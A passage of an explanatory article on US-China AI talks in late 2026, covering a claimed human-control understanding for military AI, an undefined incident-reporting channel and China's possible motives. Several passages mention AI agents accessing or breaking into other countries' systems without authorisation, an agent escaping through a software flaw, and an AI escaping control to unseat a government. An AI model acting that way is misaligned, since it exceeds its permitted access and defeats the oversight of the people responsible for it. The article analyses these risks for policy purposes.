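The Chinese account of the talks on 19 November contains one sentence from Xi about AI, in which he called for closer communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan", but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says this covers the whole relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as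 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", without describing any safety mechanism.

Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people would have to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

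The most important claims about Shenzhen came after Trump and Bessent returned to Washington. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

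Trump's announcement was a change from September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was. KJZZ points out that growing technology outages in the United States had recently led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But the new position is consistent with his speech in Shenzhen, where he objected to global regulation, because an arrangement between two presidents would give other countries no say in American policy.

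The military understanding would go further than the 2024 pledge because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But the evidence for it is weaker. VOA notes that it does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, so the public has only Bessent's account of it.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation", in the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A rule covering every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target during a battle, but one covering only the launch of major operations might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military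 AI*.

Even a clear rule might not do much in a war, because an officer who takes two seconds to approve a strike recommended by a computer is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Liao thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both countries spell out which decisions people must make.

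### What has happened since

By early December neither government seemed to have announced that the November session of the AI dialogue had taken place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have counted as the session. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's September wording as a reference to that meeting, and Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, sat beside Trump there. If the meeting did count, the two sides discussed AI in the same afternoon as trade, drugs and Taiwan, and wouldn't have had much time to compare methods for testing models.

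There was no public sign that the incident channel was working either. In his November speech, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, and VOA noted that he didn't say whether it was operating.

| Commitment | Who has described it | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Both governments | Outsiders can't check |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing | One session, in September |
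| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | None announced |
| People involved in military decisions | Bessent | No published text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | No published details |

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for that meeting. Trade may well take priority, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January.

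Two American specialists expect little more from the talks for now. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. His reason is that China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but that an AI arms-control treaty is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

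### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The published texts don't define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

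Whether an incident had to be reported would often depend on which of these definitions was used. If an American agent broke into a Chinese university's network and only read a few files, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one could delay warnings until after the damage was done.

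Melanie Sisson of Brookings would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim could use the channel to ask who was responsible, and a government that discovered criminals attacking from its territory could say that it wasn't involved. A government that had ordered the attack would be very unlikely to admit it.

It is also unclear who would answer. ABP Live reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so officials don't know whom to contact. Bessent and Vice Premier He run the dialogue, but a treasury secretary isn't the obvious person to call about a cyberattack. Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes. Sisson thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the presidents.

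The governments also haven't said whether the side that receives a warning would have to investigate, share what it finds, hold off from retaliating or do anything at all. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an accident wasn't a deliberate attack. An attacker would also claim it was an accident, so the engineers receiving the message would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions and activity records.

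But that evidence may be secret. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a widely used program, a full explanation would reveal the flaw to the other country's hackers. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A government can report only the accidents it hears about, so Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents.

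### What the record says about China's motives

If Xi's main worry were an AI that escaped control and removed the Party from power, we would expect China to press Washington to restrain the most advanced US labs, which China can't regulate. No such request has become public. Chinese officials have called in general terms for human control of AI, and for global rules.

China may have asked in private. An unnamed US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks in September reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Xi has also repeatedly raised the subject since July, whereas his diplomats in Geneva had dismissed it. So Chinese concern about control has probably grown. But none of these statements links that concern to the Party's survival, and Chen Yixin's article, which does discuss threats to the Party, is mostly about human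 enemies.

Wanting relief from chip controls explains more of what Chinese officials have asked for. They brought up the controls in Geneva and were still complaining about American restrictions in November 2026. An article republished by NDTV cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls and that Trump is Xi's best option.

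The talks have brought no relief, which counts against this explanation. Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they weren't part of the September negotiations. Washington then tightened the rules, and China kept talking. That makes sense only if Beijing hopes to prevent something worse. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have signalled that they will push for stricter controls.

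Trade could also explain much of the timing. The AI agreement came out of the same talks as the tariff arrangements, and China's commerce ministry listed it among their results. An incident channel requires very little and makes a summit look more successful, so Beijing might have accepted it to help protect the trade truce. But trade doesn't easily explain why Xi warned about loss of control in his July speech in Shanghai, which he gave to guests from many countries, not to American trade negotiators.

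Prestige is a harder motive to test. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the Los Angeles Times that the state visits serve China's long-standing desire for respect, and that the ceremonies let Xi show that other countries treat China as a major power. AI talks between what Xi called the two "leading nations" do the same. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. But a government that wanted only prestige would have little reason to staff the channel with competent people, because the prestige comes from announcing it.

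In 2026, AI agents built by American companies acted on other people's systems without authorisation. This gave both governments a practical reason to want a way to warn each other of such incidents, and that reason applies no matter who rules China.

These motives can coexist, and the agreements so far don't do much to separate them because they cost so little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that fear of losing control to AI is China's main motive. If a government with that fear would agree to an incident channel 90 percent of the time, and a government without it 80 percent of the time, news of the agreement should raise the observer's estimate to

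0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8)

or about 53 percent. An expensive offer would reveal much more. If a frightened government would let foreign inspectors into its data centres 20 percent of the time and any other government only 2 percent of the time, such an offer should raise the estimate to about 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but China has made no public offer of that sort, and neither has the United States.
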